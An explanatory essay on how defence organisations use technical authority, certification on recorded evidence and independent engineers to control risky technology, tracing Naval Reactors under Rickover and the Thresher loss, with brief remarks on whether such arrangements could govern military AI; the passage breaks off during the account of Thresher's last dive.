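# How defence organisations control high-risk technology through technical authority, and whether the same designs can govern advanced AI

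## Why risky military technology needs someone who can say no

Technical authority is the power of a named engineer or office to set technical requirements and to refuse work or equipment that does not meet them. Defence organisations rely on it for nuclear reactors, submarines, missiles and military aircraft, because the people who most want a machine in service are seldom the best judges of whether it is ready. They combine it with certification based on recorded evidence, engineers whose careers do not depend on the programme they check, single leaders with wide powers over a project, and long training for crews. These arrangements were all developed for physical machines. Armed forces now also want to use advanced AI, and whether the same arrangements would work for it depends on what they were meant to prevent.

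### What makes a military technology high-risk

Military commanders regret deaths in training but regard them as part of preparing for war. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) reports that over 5,000 US service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020. Accidents of every kind caused nearly 32 per cent of deaths in the services over those years. Scharre, director of studies at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called this business as usual.

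A dangerous technology is high-risk in the sense used here when an organisation cannot learn to manage the danger from routine accidents. Trucks don't qualify, because they overturn often enough for an army to learn how often and why, and to change its driving course. Rare catastrophes are the clearest case where this kind of learning fails. Suppose each of fifty submarines has a 1-in-1,000 chance of sinking in any given year. The fleet then has about a 61 per cent chance of getting through a decade without a loss. If the risk is three times as high, the chance is still about 22 per cent. A decade without a loss therefore gives an admiral little evidence about which risk the fleet faces, and a single sinking can kill everyone aboard.

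Poor understanding makes this worse. The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that tilts its rotors to fly like either a helicopter or a plane, crashed four times during development, killing 30 service members. One hazard was vortex ring state, in which a rotor descends into its own disturbed air and loses lift. The programme ran only 33 of the 103 tests it had planned for this hazard. Government auditors blamed schedule pressure. In April 2000, vortex ring state caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme manager later said that meeting a funding deadline had been "more important than making sure we'd done all the testing we could". Scharre pointed out that nobody had knowingly traded 30 lives for an aircraft. The people in charge did not know the accident rate, and they had skipped tests that could have helped them estimate it.

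Rivalry between states can also make military technology riskier. Political scientists call it a "security dilemma" when the steps one state takes to protect itself leave others less secure, so that they may respond in kind. Scharre denied that military AI amounted to an arms race, since one estimate put US defence spending on it at about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget in 2020. But he thought that the mere belief in a race could lead officials to cut testing short. Military bureaucracy is slow, but that offers little protection. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to get from first concept to first operational deployment, yet the Pentagon put it into production before its first test flight.

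### Danzig's argument: superiority is not security

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, generalised these worries in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018). The United States pursues technological superiority largely to deter attack. But deterrence can't prevent accidents, because nobody intends them; in Danzig's words, it "discourages malevolence, not inadvertence". New military technology also spreads soon after it is invented, often to states with lower safety standards and smaller safety budgets. Each state that adopts it adds systems that can fail and can interact with other states' systems. A country can therefore achieve technological superiority and still end up more exposed to accidents than when it began.

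Danzig's forecast concerned technologies that are complex, opaque, novel and interactive. This means, roughly, that they have many parts that affect one another, even experts cannot readily see why they behave as they do, they have little service history, and their behaviour depends on other systems, including an opponent's. He expected these technologies to lead to accidents, sabotage and "emergent effects", meaning behaviour that arises from the combination of parts even when each part works as designed. He concluded that the American security establishment would lose control of its creations on a number of occasions.

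Danzig reasoned from experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and digital information systems. He offered no accident rates and held that nobody can estimate the risks reliably, so his argument is a reason to prepare for loss of control but not a basis for estimating how often it will happen. He also saw little and shrinking benefit in keeping "humans in the loop" to approve what machines do, which is the usual reassurance. Scharre's work suggests one reason, which is that when a rival's machines decide faster than people can, a commander may feel that insisting on human approval means choosing to lose.

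There is also evidence on the other side. Scharre described the US submarine force as an exception to the military's usual tolerance of accidents, and credited strict procedures such as SUBSAFE, the Navy's programme for certifying that a submarine can keep water out and recover from flooding. Soviet and Russian submariners have had a much higher accident rate. If two navies get such different results with comparably complex machines, organisation probably matters a great deal, although submarines are no longer novel in Danzig's sense.

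He proposed planning for failure, designing systems that fail less badly, and agreeing reporting systems, shared controls and treaties with opponents. These are tasks for governments and designers, but somebody inside a programme still has to decide whether a particular machine is fit to use.

### Three roles and what each is rewarded for

The programme manager is accountable for delivering a system on time, within budget and to its required performance. *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, guidance from the Defense Acquisition University, the Pentagon's school for its buyers, describes the job as making trade-offs among cost, schedule and performance. Managers get credit for delivery, and a missed date is much easier to see than a small increase in the chance of a disaster ten years later.

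The holder of technical authority gets credit for being right about the engineering. This creates its own bias, towards refusal, because an engineer who refuses everything is never blamed for approving a ship that sinks. The Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which buys and maintains the US Navy's ships, tries to correct for this. According to a NAVSEA briefing, engineers who hold a "warrant", a formal grant of authority over one technical area, have a duty to give programme managers feasible options as well as to stay independent of them.

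Operators are the people who use the system. Their service rewards them for completing missions, and they can die if the engineering is wrong, yet they cannot inspect most of what they depend on. Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan, then in charge of ship design and engineering at NAVSEA, told Congress that crews need full confidence in their submarine at sea so that they can concentrate on operating it (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003). He added that many designers and senior managers routinely ride along on sea trials, where they share the crew's risk for a few days.

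### A pipe joint, one week before sailing

Suppose a submarine finishing a long overhaul is due to leave for sea trials in seven days. An inspector runs an ultrasonic test on a joint in a pipe that carries seawater at full outside pressure. The metal has bonded over less of the joint than the specification requires. Nobody expects the joint to fail on this voyage, but failure can't be ruled out.

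The programme manager sees a ten-day repair, a missed deadline and another ship waiting for the dock. The captain wants to sail on time with a crew he has spent months preparing, and to return safely. The engineer wants the joint to meet the specification, or evidence that the shortfall is harmless.

The submarine needs certification before it can go to sea. Certification is a formal decision, based on stated evidence, that a system may be used within stated limits. The Navy calls this evidence objective quality evidence, meaning a recorded fact about a part or piece of work, based on measurement or test, that another person can check. Sullivan insisted that the Navy cannot certify work if the record is missing, however skilled the person who did it. Here the record exists, but it shows that the joint does not meet the requirement. The yard must therefore repair the joint or obtain a waiver,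 which is recorded permission to depart from a requirement, granted by someone with the authority to do so.

The programme manager cannot approve a departure from technical requirements. Under the arrangement Sullivan described, the engineer who holds the warrant for the technical area makes that decision, and must identify the risk and find it acceptable before approving the departure. Where a Navy office supervises a private shipbuilder, NAVSEA's *Engineering and Technical Oversight* (2019) has a "waterfront chief engineer" judge first whether work conforms, how much a departure matters and what to do about it. Questions that need higher guidance go up a technical chain. Under a NAVSEA instruction, that chain includes deputy warranting officers, who cover broad fields, then the command's chief engineer and finally its commander. An engineer can also attach conditions to an approval, and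 might allow the submarine to sail but restrict its depth until the yard can replace the joint.

A waiver settles whether the departure is tolerable as engineering. A named official must still decide whether to operate the ship despite the known hazard, and a decision to do so is called risk acceptance. In Sullivan's Navy, the Deputy Commander for Undersea Warfare certified a submarine after a major overhaul. The programme manager presented the file with the technical authority and a separate safety and quality office present and in agreement, and any of them could stop the process until the problem was resolved. The file includes the waiver, so in this example the official who signs accepts the risk knowingly. The captain will be aboard, but he approves neither the waiver nor the risk.

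Showing that a depth limit is enough requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The argument here might have three steps: the measured bond can carry the load at the reduced depth with a margin to spare; if the bond fails anyway, a valve upstream will isolate the pipe; and the crew can close that valve before the compartment takes on too much water. Each step needs its own support and can be challenged separately. The last step depends on people, so calculation can't settle it. Even if a yard engineer can close the valve in eight seconds in daylight, a tired sailor may not be able to find it in the dark. This step therefore needs operational testing, in which typical users test the system in realistic conditions, separately from the developer's own tests.

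If the engineer instead reported to the programme manager, he would write her appraisal and control her budget. Without ordering her to lie, he could ask whether she is sure, whether the specification is conservative, and whether the joint could wait until the next docking. These are fair questions that a good engineer would ask herself, but they all push her towards approval, they come from the man who decides her promotion, and nobody of equal standing is asking what happens if the joint fails at depth. She would probably approve the waiver, perhaps without the depth limit. Or she might decide that the reading was within the instrument's margin of error, and no waiver would be written. That would be worse, because the certifying official would then accept a risk he had never heard of.

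*Technical Authority*, a paper for a society of weight engineers that draws on a major submarine programme, says the two chains are separated to shield engineering calculations and decisions from financial and schedule influences. It also describes how the system fails in real programmes. Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who led the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, wanted a standing process that did not need top managers to intervene. He warned that cost and schedule pressures would return in a year or 18 months, SpaceNews reported in 2003.

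Full separation is rare even in the Navy. The waterfront chief engineer in the NAVSEA manual answers to the Navy's chief engineer on technical matters and also to the local command, whose goals include delivering on time and within budget. This arrangement can help, because an engineer who works beside the builders knows what they are doing and can catch faults early. A complete outsider is freer to refuse but also more likely to delay a ship over a minor problem. The Navy does insist that engineers be able to take technical matters to a higher authority outside the programme. In Sullivan's account, his own engineering directorate had the final word on SUBSAFE's technical requirements.

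### Advanced AI and its military appeal

Advanced AI consists of general-purpose models, and agents built on them, whose abilities and failures nobody can fully specify beforehand. A model is a program that learns its behaviour from large amounts of data, and an agent is a model with tools that let it carry out long tasks with little supervision. Much of the attraction for a defence organisation is that the same model might summarise intelligence reports, write software and help to plan an operation. Speed is also attractive. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes how the Pentagon's "third offset", a strategy for keeping its lead over rivals, sought quicker decisions from people and machines working together. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, one guest pictured swarms that attack from several directions at once and communications networks that repair themselves, but expected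 the larger change in command and control, where machines could coordinate forces at a speed and scale beyond human staffs. Commanders therefore have good reasons to want the technology early, but Danzig had already put AI among the technologies he expected to escape control.

### Getting into service and staying under control

People who write about military technology often treat getting it into service and keeping it under control as a single aim. A programme manager with money, wide powers and a deadline can do a great deal to get a technology into service, and the result is easy to measure in dates and deliveries. Keeping it under control takes decades, passes to people who never met the designers, and succeeds when nothing goes wrong. Will Roper, then the US Air Force's chief buyer, called in 2020 for using AI "safely and effectively", but Scharre read his overriding message as a call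 for the Pentagon to move faster. An organisation could follow the advice to move faster perfectly without learning how to use AI safely and effectively.

The pipe joint matters for both aims. It must pass its checks before the submarine sails and still be sound after years of corrosion and repair. That is why Sullivan described certification as something the Navy maintains for the life of the ship. But the features that make a machine controllable later have to be built in while the programme is still racing to deliver it. In his report for CNAS, Danzig gave the example of insecure digital information systems. Once an organisation depends on a technology, he wrote, countering loss of control is extremely expensive and may be impossible.

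## Technical authority over a whole technology: Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors, the joint US Navy and Department of Energy office that controls every US naval reactor from design to disposal, holds technical authority in its strongest form. An engineer with a warrant can refuse a bad pipe joint, but other people choose the pipe, hire the yard and design the submarine. Naval Reactors' engineers choose the type of reactor, write the specifications, watch the factories and shipyards, and set the rules for running the plant at sea.

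Hyman Rickover, a naval engineer, built Naval Reactors in the late 1940s and ran it until 1982. *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (Duncan, 1990) describes his methods in detail. Duncan, a government historian, talked with Rickover for years and had access to his files. Rickover never saw the finished manuscript, but he had asked for the history and given Duncan an office and a research assistant. Duncan also came to think him a great man. Duncan's description of how Naval Reactors worked is therefore easier to rely on than his judgment of whether it worked well.

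### Two jobs held by one man

Rickover tried out his approach during the Second World War, when he ran the electrical section of the Bureau of Ships, the Navy office that designed and bought ships. Most sections administered contracts and left design to field offices, but Rickover kept the technical work in his own section, which grew from 23 people in 1938 to 343 by May 1945. He also visited every battle-damaged ship he could and learned that new mines could leave a hull almost intact while the shock wrecked the electrical equipment inside. He fought successfully for a programme of shock tests.

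In 1946 the Navy sent Rickover and a few other officers to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, one of the sites of the atomic bomb project, to learn about reactors. Nobody knew whether a nuclear ship was possible. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 also split the job in two, giving reactor development to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, while the Navy went on building ships. Through what Duncan called hard work and skilful manoeuvring, Rickover came to lead both halves, as chief of the commission's Naval Reactors Branch and an assistant chief of the Bureau of Ships.

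Rickover's two posts, as a Navy engineering officer and a commission official, together gave him powers that neither would have given him alone. His Navy post gave him no authority over captains at sea, but his commission post gave him a duty to make sure that reactors operated safely. In the 1960s his adviser William Wegner used that duty as the basis for boards of nuclear-trained officers, who examined the plant and crew of every nuclear ship at least once a year. Rickover chose every member and received every report. Both organisations also funded the work. The commission owned the two laboratories that designed the reactors, Bettis (run by Westinghouse) and Knolls (run by General Electric), and the Navy paid for most of the plants that went into ships.

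Congress also supported him. The Navy passed him over for promotion in 1951 and again in 1952, which under its rules would have forced him out in 1953. The Senate refused to approve that year's list of new admirals, and the Navy gave way. From 1964 onwards, the Navy and the commission had to agree every two years to keep him, and each renewal was harder to get than the last. In practice, the authority to say no to the Navy depended on a legal division between two agencies, on ships that worked, and on supporters in Congress.

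### How the office kept control of the work

Rickover decided early that engineering rather than science would dominate the programme, and that his own engineers would make the technical decisions instead of leaving them to the contractors. Making those decisions was hard because much of the knowledge needed to write specifications did not yet exist. Before the office could say which metal a contractor must use, somebody had to find out how metals behaved after long exposure to radiation.

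Rickover assumed at first that industry's existing standards would do for ordinary parts. He discovered that manufacturers treated many of them as goals and written procedures as useful guides. He responded by making the language stricter, so that "should" was as binding as "shall" in the office's manuals.

Three groups in Washington examined each problem. Technical section heads were each responsible for one kind of component or material, such as valves. Project officers were each responsible for a whole class of ship, and a business group handled contracts and money. Rickover wanted technical recommendations to reach him without any allowance for cost or schedule, which he called "political" considerations. He accepted that these might have to decide the matter, but weighing them was his job. The Navy's later system of warrants gives engineering and schedule separate chains of command,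 whereas in Rickover's office he had authority over both.

Rickover worked hard to hear bad news before anyone had softened it. By 1980 he had 17 field offices at laboratories, shipyards and plants. Each representative wrote him a weekly letter and telephoned on fixed days, even with nothing to report. Assistants wrote their own reports, which the head of the office could comment on but not change. If he crossed out a paragraph as too minor, it had to remain legible. In Washington, Rickover received pink carbon copies of letters that young engineers had drafted, and no supervisor could intercept the copies.

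The representatives could tell a contractor what was wrong but not what to do about it, because a contractor who followed their instructions could blame them for the result. Rickover also forbade them and their families to socialise with contractors. Edward Beach, a retired submarine captain who wrote the foreword to Duncan's book, recalled that people called them "Rickover's spies".

Occasionally Rickover sent a larger team. Duncan described one audit in which about a dozen engineers spent a week comparing a shipyard's work with its written instructions. The yard had a month or two of warning, because the aim was to find the causes of poor work, not to catch people out. One man studied X-ray films of welds for hours and found one misfiled. Others followed one job from the first work order to the last signature. Two more sat in on an oral examination in which a candidate for a radiation-control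 post had to deal with an imaginary burst hose and slightly radioactive water on the dock floor. The team found that many of the yard's best engineers were sitting in offices when they were needed on the waterfront. The shipyard commander received the written findings on Friday morning and answered to Rickover for them that afternoon.

Rickover's power to reject finished work backed all this up. According to Beach, he would have completed installations ripped out and replaced on the mere suspicion that something was wrong. This was expensive, but it meant contractors couldn't count on inspectors accepting work because it was already installed, so they had more reason to get it right the first time.

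The same office also handled repairs, refuelling and spare parts once the plants were in service, which gave its engineers a reason to design plants that could be maintained for decades. Rickover was proud that the Navy could fill over 90 per cent of requests for reactor spares from stock, against 70 per cent for its other equipment.

The system sometimes missed serious problems. Duncan mentioned one case in which minor problems had built up and everyone knew about some of them. Neither the field representatives nor the engineers in Washington realised that the problems were serious when taken together, or that a manager was struggling with the work. Rickover sometimes doubted that the audits did much lasting good, because a yard could lose its gains as soon as a less competent commander arrived.

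### Sodium or water

Rickover used this authority on a large question when choosing the coolant for submarine reactors. In a pressurised-water reactor, pumps push water through the hot core under enough pressure to stop it boiling. The water then heats a separate loop, where steam forms and drives a turbine. The rival design cooled the core with liquid sodium. *Seawolf Tries Sodium* (Davis, 2017) recounts that some people expected the sodium plant to be better. Its pumps had no moving parts and needed only a quarter of the power of those in the water-cooled design.

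The sodium project began with General Electric, not Rickover. A Naval Submarine League article traces it to 1946, when the company started work on a sodium-cooled reactor meant to produce more nuclear fuel than it burned. After running into budget trouble, it became a submarine project in 1950. Rickover then had both the sodium-cooled design and a water-cooled design built at full scale. Each had a prototype on land, arranged as if inside a submarine, and a ship that followed soon after. The water-cooled plant went into *Nautilus* and the sodium plant into *Seawolf*.

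Sodium reacts violently with water, and in this plant only the walls of the steam generator's tubes kept them apart. *Nuclear Navy 1946-1962* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1974) explains that the engineers at Knolls gave the tubes double walls with mercury in between, so that mercury in the sodium, or steam in the mercury, would reveal a leak. The prototype started up in the spring of 1955, more than two years after the water-cooled one, and in June it ran at full power for the equivalent of over 2,000 miles. In July, traces of mercury turned up in the sodium. By the end of the summer there were also leaks in the superheaters, which raise the temperature of the steam.

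*Seawolf* was already afloat, so it was too late to fit new equipment before the first trials. In August 1956 the crew ran the submarine's plant at full power alongside the dock, and the plant failed too, with two cracks in the steam piping and a leak in a superheater. Rickover later told Congress that finding and fixing one small leak had taken three months of round-the-clock work. Engineers bypassed the superheaters and plugged some of the tubes, which left *Seawolf* with about 90 per cent of its speed.

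In November 1956 Rickover told the Atomic Energy Commission that he would replace the sodium plant with a water-cooled one. The leaks influenced his decision, but Hewlett and Duncan thought the general limits of sodium systems had influenced it more. Sodium plants were expensive to build and complicated to run, and even a minor fault could shut one down for a long time, in large part because of radiation. Davis quoted Rickover's testimony that sodium became 30,000 times as radioactive as water, with a half-life of 14.7 hours against about eight seconds. A day after shutdown, roughly a third of the sodium's radioactivity would remain, whereas the water's would have died away within minutes. A crew with a broken plant in the middle of the ocean could not wait days before repairing it. Rickover said that sodium might suit power stations on shore but was "too dangerous for a ship".

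Rickover rejected the sodium-cooled plant in *Seawolf*, although a manager whose job was to deliver a nuclear submarine could have called the boat a success. It travelled more than 71,000 miles on sodium, and a timeline by NR-HA, a website on the history of naval reactors, lists a 60-day submerged run in 1958. Rickover gave more weight to what would happen after a failure. He was also able to reject the plant because he already had a better one in *Nautilus*. Hewlett and Duncan pointed out that if the *Nautilus* plant had failed, the Navy would have had to solve the sodium problems. By luck, the shape of the hull had made *Seawolf*'s reactor compartment larger than the sodium plant needed, so a water-cooled plant could fit. The submarine rejoined the fleet with one in September 1960.

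### What Rickover meant by the discipline of technology

Rickover often called his approach "the discipline of technology", a phrase Duncan used as the subtitle of his book. The central idea is that an organisation must adapt to its technology, because the reverse will not happen. As Rickover put it, "You can't argue with technology." For example, an admiral can order a crew to sail on a particular day, but his order will not prevent a steam pipe from cracking.

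Duncan drew several demands from this. Engineers never have complete data about an advanced machine, so they must test materials and components exhaustively. They must also consider carefully how well a design suits its use, which is why the same person could reject sodium for a submarine but allow that it might have advantages on land. Finally, a specific person must be responsible. Rickover held that a person could share or delegate responsibility without having any less of it. He argued that nobody had ever really been responsible unless someone could point to the responsible individual when something went wrong.

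Rickover was dismissive of management theory. When a Senate subcommittee asked him in January 1958 how to catch up with the Soviet Union in space, he said that organisation was the easiest part and that they should find a good person, protect that person from trivia and judge the results. The chairman, Lyndon Johnson, agreed that people mattered but did not believe they could work well without good organisation. Rickover's own practice tends to support Johnson's view, since the weekly letters, the reports that nobody could edit and the ban on dinners with contractors were all forms of organisation.

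The phrase covers so much of what Rickover did that it would be hard to tell when someone had broken it. It is easier to check whether someone has followed the eleven design principles in Duncan's Appendix 1, which come from evidence Rickover gave to Congress in 1982.

Several deal with what to put in a ship. Designers should avoid committing crews to highly developmental and untried systems. They should choose materials proven in similar uses, and include enough backup that equipment can fail, as it inevitably will, without harming the ship or crew. The plant should be inherently stable, so that operators need to do little when conditions change in expected ways. It should be simple enough for them to control directly, without relying mainly on automatic systems.

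Other principles concern proof. Suppliers must put critical components through accelerated life tests, which wear them out faster than normal service would. Engineers must confirm designs with analysis, full-scale mock-ups and tests, and try each new reactor design in a prototype on land. Specially trained inspectors should check parts during manufacture and accept only those that meet the specification. Operators must train on real reactors, because Rickover did not accept simulators. The last principle is to concentrate on preventing accidents, not merely coping with them.

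Rickover did not always follow the rule about prototypes. In 1955 he wanted a smaller reactor for a new class of submarines, and there was no time to build a complete one on land first. According to Hewlett and Duncan, Bettis planned instead to test a core in the existing *Nautilus* prototype, and the shipbuilder made a wooden model of the whole reactor compartment. When Rickover's staff could not agree which of two steam generator designs was better, he decided to use both in the first submarines. The gamble succeeded. But a shipyard that wanted to skip a test for lack of time would have needed permission from Rickover's office, whereas the office was in effect deciding whether to grant itself a waiver when it departed from the rule.

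### A law to outlast the founder

At the end of 1981 John Lehman, the Secretary of the Navy, announced that he would not reappoint Rickover, who was about to turn 82. President Reagan then signed Executive Order 12344, which took effect on 1 February 1982, the day Admiral Kinnaird McKee took over. The order's stated purpose was to preserve the programme's "basic structure, policies, and practices" (Reagan Library, 1982).

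The order keeps the joint appointment, so one director heads both the Navy's half of the programme and the half that the Department of Energy inherited from the Atomic Energy Commission. The director may be a civilian or a naval officer but must have technical experience in naval nuclear propulsion. An officer in the post is nominated for the rank of full admiral, reports directly to the Chief of Naval Operations (the Navy's senior officer), and has direct access to the Secretary of the Navy and the Secretary of Energy. The director's duties run from research and design through construction, certification and refuelling to "ultimate disposition", and include a say in who operates the plants.

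The director serves an eight-year term. Naval officers usually change jobs every few years, too soon to see how a reactor design turns out. Rickover had stayed much longer, but from 1964 he had to win a renewal every two years. Under the order, the Secretary of the Navy and the Secretary of Energy must both agree to end or extend a term, so a Navy secretary who wants ships sooner cannot dismiss the director alone.

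Congress wrote the Naval Reactors executive order into law, first in the defence authorisation act for 1985, so a later president cannot simply revoke it, as presidents normally can with executive orders. When the Department of Energy's nuclear security work moved into a new agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, Congress made the head of Naval Reactors a deputy administrator there with the same functions, under the U.S. Code section *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors*. The current provision, the U.S. Code section *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), dates from December 2025 and keeps the order in force "until changed by law".

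### The safety record and who keeps it

In *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (July 2026), Brandon Williams, who heads the National Nuclear Security Administration, gave the latest official total of over 179 million miles on nuclear power, without a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that had harmed people or the environment. Duncan gave over 49 million miles and 2,300 reactor-years up to the end of January 1982, so roughly 130 million miles, or nearly three-quarters of the total, came after Rickover left.

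Williams is a former submarine officer who calls Rickover one of his heroes, and his agency shares responsibility for the programme. The claim is also carefully limited to accidents that did harm, so it doesn't show how often plants shut down unexpectedly or how many faults crews caught in time.

Scharre's comparison with Soviet and Russian submariners, who have had a much higher accident rate, points in the same direction. But it covers submarine accidents in general, so it can't show how much of the gap came from reactors, let alone from how each navy supervised them.

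### Promoting nuclear power and judging its safety

A technical authority is independent if its funding, promotion and chain of command do not run through the programme manager. Naval Reactors is independent of shipyards and of officials trying to finish a submarine on time, but not on questions about nuclear propulsion itself, because there its director is the programme manager. The 1982 order makes the same person responsible for developing and buying reactors and for "prescribing and enforcing" the safety standards they must meet. The civilian agency was not an outside check, because Rickover also ran its naval reactor work.

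A dispute with General Electric shows what worried people at the time. In 1955 the company proposed to study reactors for surface ships with a firm of naval architects and a shipbuilder. It later offered to pay a quarter of the cost if it could choose the staff and direct the work. Rickover objected that the idea had no engineering substance. The chief of the Bureau of Ships went ahead anyway, and in July 1957 the companies recommended a gas-cooled reactor, which they claimed would be much lighter. Rickover's staff had already rejected gas cooling for ships, and they easily refuted the claim about weight. Even so, it took them until late 1958 to stop the proposal.

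Hewlett and Duncan thought that Rickover was probably right about the technology, but that the Navy's leaders were reasonable to question whether one group should decide which path the whole service would follow. Rickover was less dogmatic than he seemed, although his certainty and his hostility to other proposals made it easy to suspect that he was protecting his monopoly. In April 1957, while the General Electric study was under way, a congressman asked which type of reactor he would most like to go into for civilian use. According to the Naval Submarine League article, he answered "Gas cooled".

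Critics kept accusing the office of blocking a small, light, cheap reactor. Duncan replied that it had studied the alternatives thoroughly. Gas cooling needed impossibly durable fuel, and organic liquids broke down under radiation into something like tar. He also said that other navies and civilian power companies had settled on pressurised water. This last point is weaker than it looks, because Rickover's own office built the reactor at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, the first full-scale civilian nuclear power station in the United States, which gave the industry a working example of pressurised water to follow.

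Rickover's judgement was not always good. By 1955 work on a two-reactor plant for *Triton*, a submarine meant to carry warning radar, was going badly, and he saw little in the design that improved on *Nautilus*. Some members of a Navy board wanted a smaller plant, which would have made the submarine two knots slower and saved $25 million. Rickover kept the larger project going, partly to give Westinghouse a competitor in water-cooled reactors and partly because he believed two-reactor plants were the right choice for missile submarines. By the time *Triton* went to sea in 1959, advances in radar had removed the need for it, and the Navy had standardised on a different reactor. Keeping a second supplier was sensible, but Rickover was judging the prospects of a plant he wanted built.

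The fights over surface ships raised a different problem, because Congress's trust in Rickover's engineering helped him win arguments about the budget. Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, had analysts compare the costs of different ways of doing the same military job. Rickover took his case for nuclear surface ships to Congress, and Duncan titled one of his chapters on the struggle "Legislating Nuclear Power into the Fleet". By the start of 1982, about 40 per cent of the Navy's major combatant ships were nuclear-powered. Rickover's opinion deserved great weight on whether a reactor was safe to put in a cruiser, but a reactor engineer has no special authority on whether the cruiser is worth its price, which is a question of strategy and money.

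Joining the two roles still has some advantage. In an ordinary programme, a manager may deliver the machine, take the credit and move on before anything breaks. Rickover stayed for more than three decades, and he knew that even a small accident would give his enemies an excuse to remove him and might delay the whole project. His interest in promoting nuclear power therefore gave him a strong reason to keep it safe. This incentive would not have helped with a danger he failed to see, since nobody outside the office had both the knowledge and the standing to correct him.

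### The costs of one man's rule

Beach was an early supporter who called himself, in a sense, one of "Rickover's boys", but he wrote in his foreword to Duncan's book that Rickover led through fear, and that people in industry often had to be servile to protect their companies or their jobs. Rickover personally interviewed every officer who applied to the programme, and Beach found the interviews abusive and capricious, with hardly a word about nuclear engineering. Williams thought the interviews were how Rickover built a corps of exceptional quality, and described how Rickover shortened the front legs of the candidate's chair to see how people coped. Beach's account makes Williams's view hard to believe, because the candidates had already passed interviews with the staff, and Beach thought those Rickover turned away were as good as those he took.

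Duncan knew about the shouting, but he saw more give and take in the office. He described an engineer who was so angry after one tirade that he threw Rickover's in-box on the floor, yet stayed in the programme and kept Rickover's respect. When Rickover left, the hundred most senior people had served an average of fifteen years, and many of them must therefore have found the work worth the treatment. The average excludes those who had left exhausted.

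The criticism of how Rickover handled succession is more serious, because it concerns safety as well as manners. According to Beach, Rickover meant to stay for life and made sure that no heir apparent emerged: "Each was eliminated upon identification." Beach also thought that Rickover took no account of his own failing powers. Naval Reactors relied on him to read the mail, take the calls and settle the arguments, so it had no obvious way to detect when he was no longer up to the job. The decision to replace him had to come from outside, from the Secretary of the Navy.

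In May 1985 Lehman censured Rickover for accepting gifts, mostly from General Dynamics, whose Electric Boat yard was the country's main builder of attack and missile submarines. Rickover admitted taking some. Duncan wrote that a few were personal, but most were business travel and lodging or small mementoes that Rickover gave away, some to influential people. Lehman found no evidence that the gifts had led Rickover to lower his standards, and Rickover had spent the 1970s accusing Electric Boat and other yards of making false claims for money. But he had forbidden his representatives even to socialise with contractors, because he thought familiarity would warp their judgement without their noticing. By the same reasoning, the gifts could have affected his own judgement without his noticing, so the absence of any visible favour is a weak defence.

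The best reply from Rickover's defenders is that the office carried on without him. McKee promised Congress that he would not reduce standards, and two years later nearly all of the senior staff were still there. Yang's *How Hyman Rickover Built the Nuclear Navy* credits the institution he left behind with much of the Navy's success in building at least one small reactor every year since the 1950s, while civilian nuclear power stagnated. The miles travelled since 1982 are stronger evidence of continuity than McKee's promise, because other people have now run the office for longer than Rickover did.

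This reply also weakens a common excuse for Rickover. If the office could work for over forty years under other directors, it did not need him in charge to keep its standards. Beach may still be right that only someone so difficult could have forced the office on a reluctant Navy. After the 1982 order secured the office's powers and gave its director a fixed term, his successors no longer had to win that fight every two years.

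## Certification on recorded evidence: the loss of Thresher and SUBSAFE

Naval Reactors could reject a bad weld in a submarine's reactor plant, but the Navy's Bureau of Ships and its shipyards controlled most of the rest of the boat, including many of the seawater pipes. On 10 April 1963 the submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. Four months earlier its shipyard had found bad joints in those pipes and stopped looking for more. The Navy responded to the loss by creating SUBSAFE, its certification programme for submarines.

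### A known weakness in the pipes

*Thresher* was the first of a class that could dive much deeper than earlier American submarines. Seawater cooled its machinery, so at depth the cooling pipes had to withstand the same pressure as the hull. Many of the joints in these pipes were silver-brazed, which means that a worker heated two fitted pieces until an alloy of silver and copper melted and flowed into the gap between them. The joint is sound if the metal is clean, the heat is even and there is enough alloy. In 1960 nobody had a reliable way to check whether a joint was sound without cutting it open.

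Duncan described several warnings. In November 1960 a brazed joint gave way on the submarine *Barbel* near its test depth, the greatest depth at which the boat could safely operate. The boat reached the surface within three minutes, with about 18 tons of seawater aboard. The shipyard had installed a pipe of the wrong material. In August 1961 *Snook* sprang a leak for the same reason, and a search found another mix-up in a larger pipe. Both joints had passed inspection.

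Rickover decided that year to use welded joints in the seawater systems he was responsible for. Welding melts the pipes themselves together, and X-rays can show whether the weld is sound. He couldn't order the same change in the rest of the boat. In February 1962 he told the head of the Bureau of Ships that steam and seawater pipes outside the reactor plant mattered just as much to the ship's safety, but *Thresher* kept its brazed joints there.

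By then engineers had developed an ultrasonic test that could check a brazed joint without damaging it. In June 1962 the Navy set off explosive charges near *Thresher* to see how well it would withstand an attack, and 28 brazed joints failed. None of the joints that had already passed an ultrasonic test failed.

*Thresher* then returned for an overhaul to the Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, which had built it. In August the Bureau ordered the yard to keep at least one ultrasonic team on the boat and test as many joints as possible. By 29 November the team had tested 145 older joints and found that 20 of them (13.8 per cent) had less than the minimum bond. Further testing would have required stripping insulation from pipes, and the boat was already late. On 4 December the yard stopped testing older joints. The shipyard commander and the production officer knew testing had stopped, but the Bureau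 was unaware because the yard had reported neither the results nor the decision to it.

Sullivan applied the one-in-seven failure rate to the roughly 3,000 brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure, and estimated that more than 400 might have been substandard. The estimate is rough because the team had tested larger, easier-to-reach joints rather than a random sample. Weak bonds also don't always leak. But the failure rate was a reason to test more joints. By stopping, the yard in effect gave itself a waiver for every untested joint, and the officials who might have refused one didn't know there was a problem.

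### The last dive

*Thresher*'s captain, Dean Axene, had reported in November 1962 that flooding at test depth was the greatest potential danger to the boat. The Navy, short of nuclear-trained officers, moved him to another submarine in January. His replacement, John Harvey, had only three officers who had been aboard for any significant time. In a drill at the dock about a week before sailing, the crew took 20 minutes to isolate a simulated leak.

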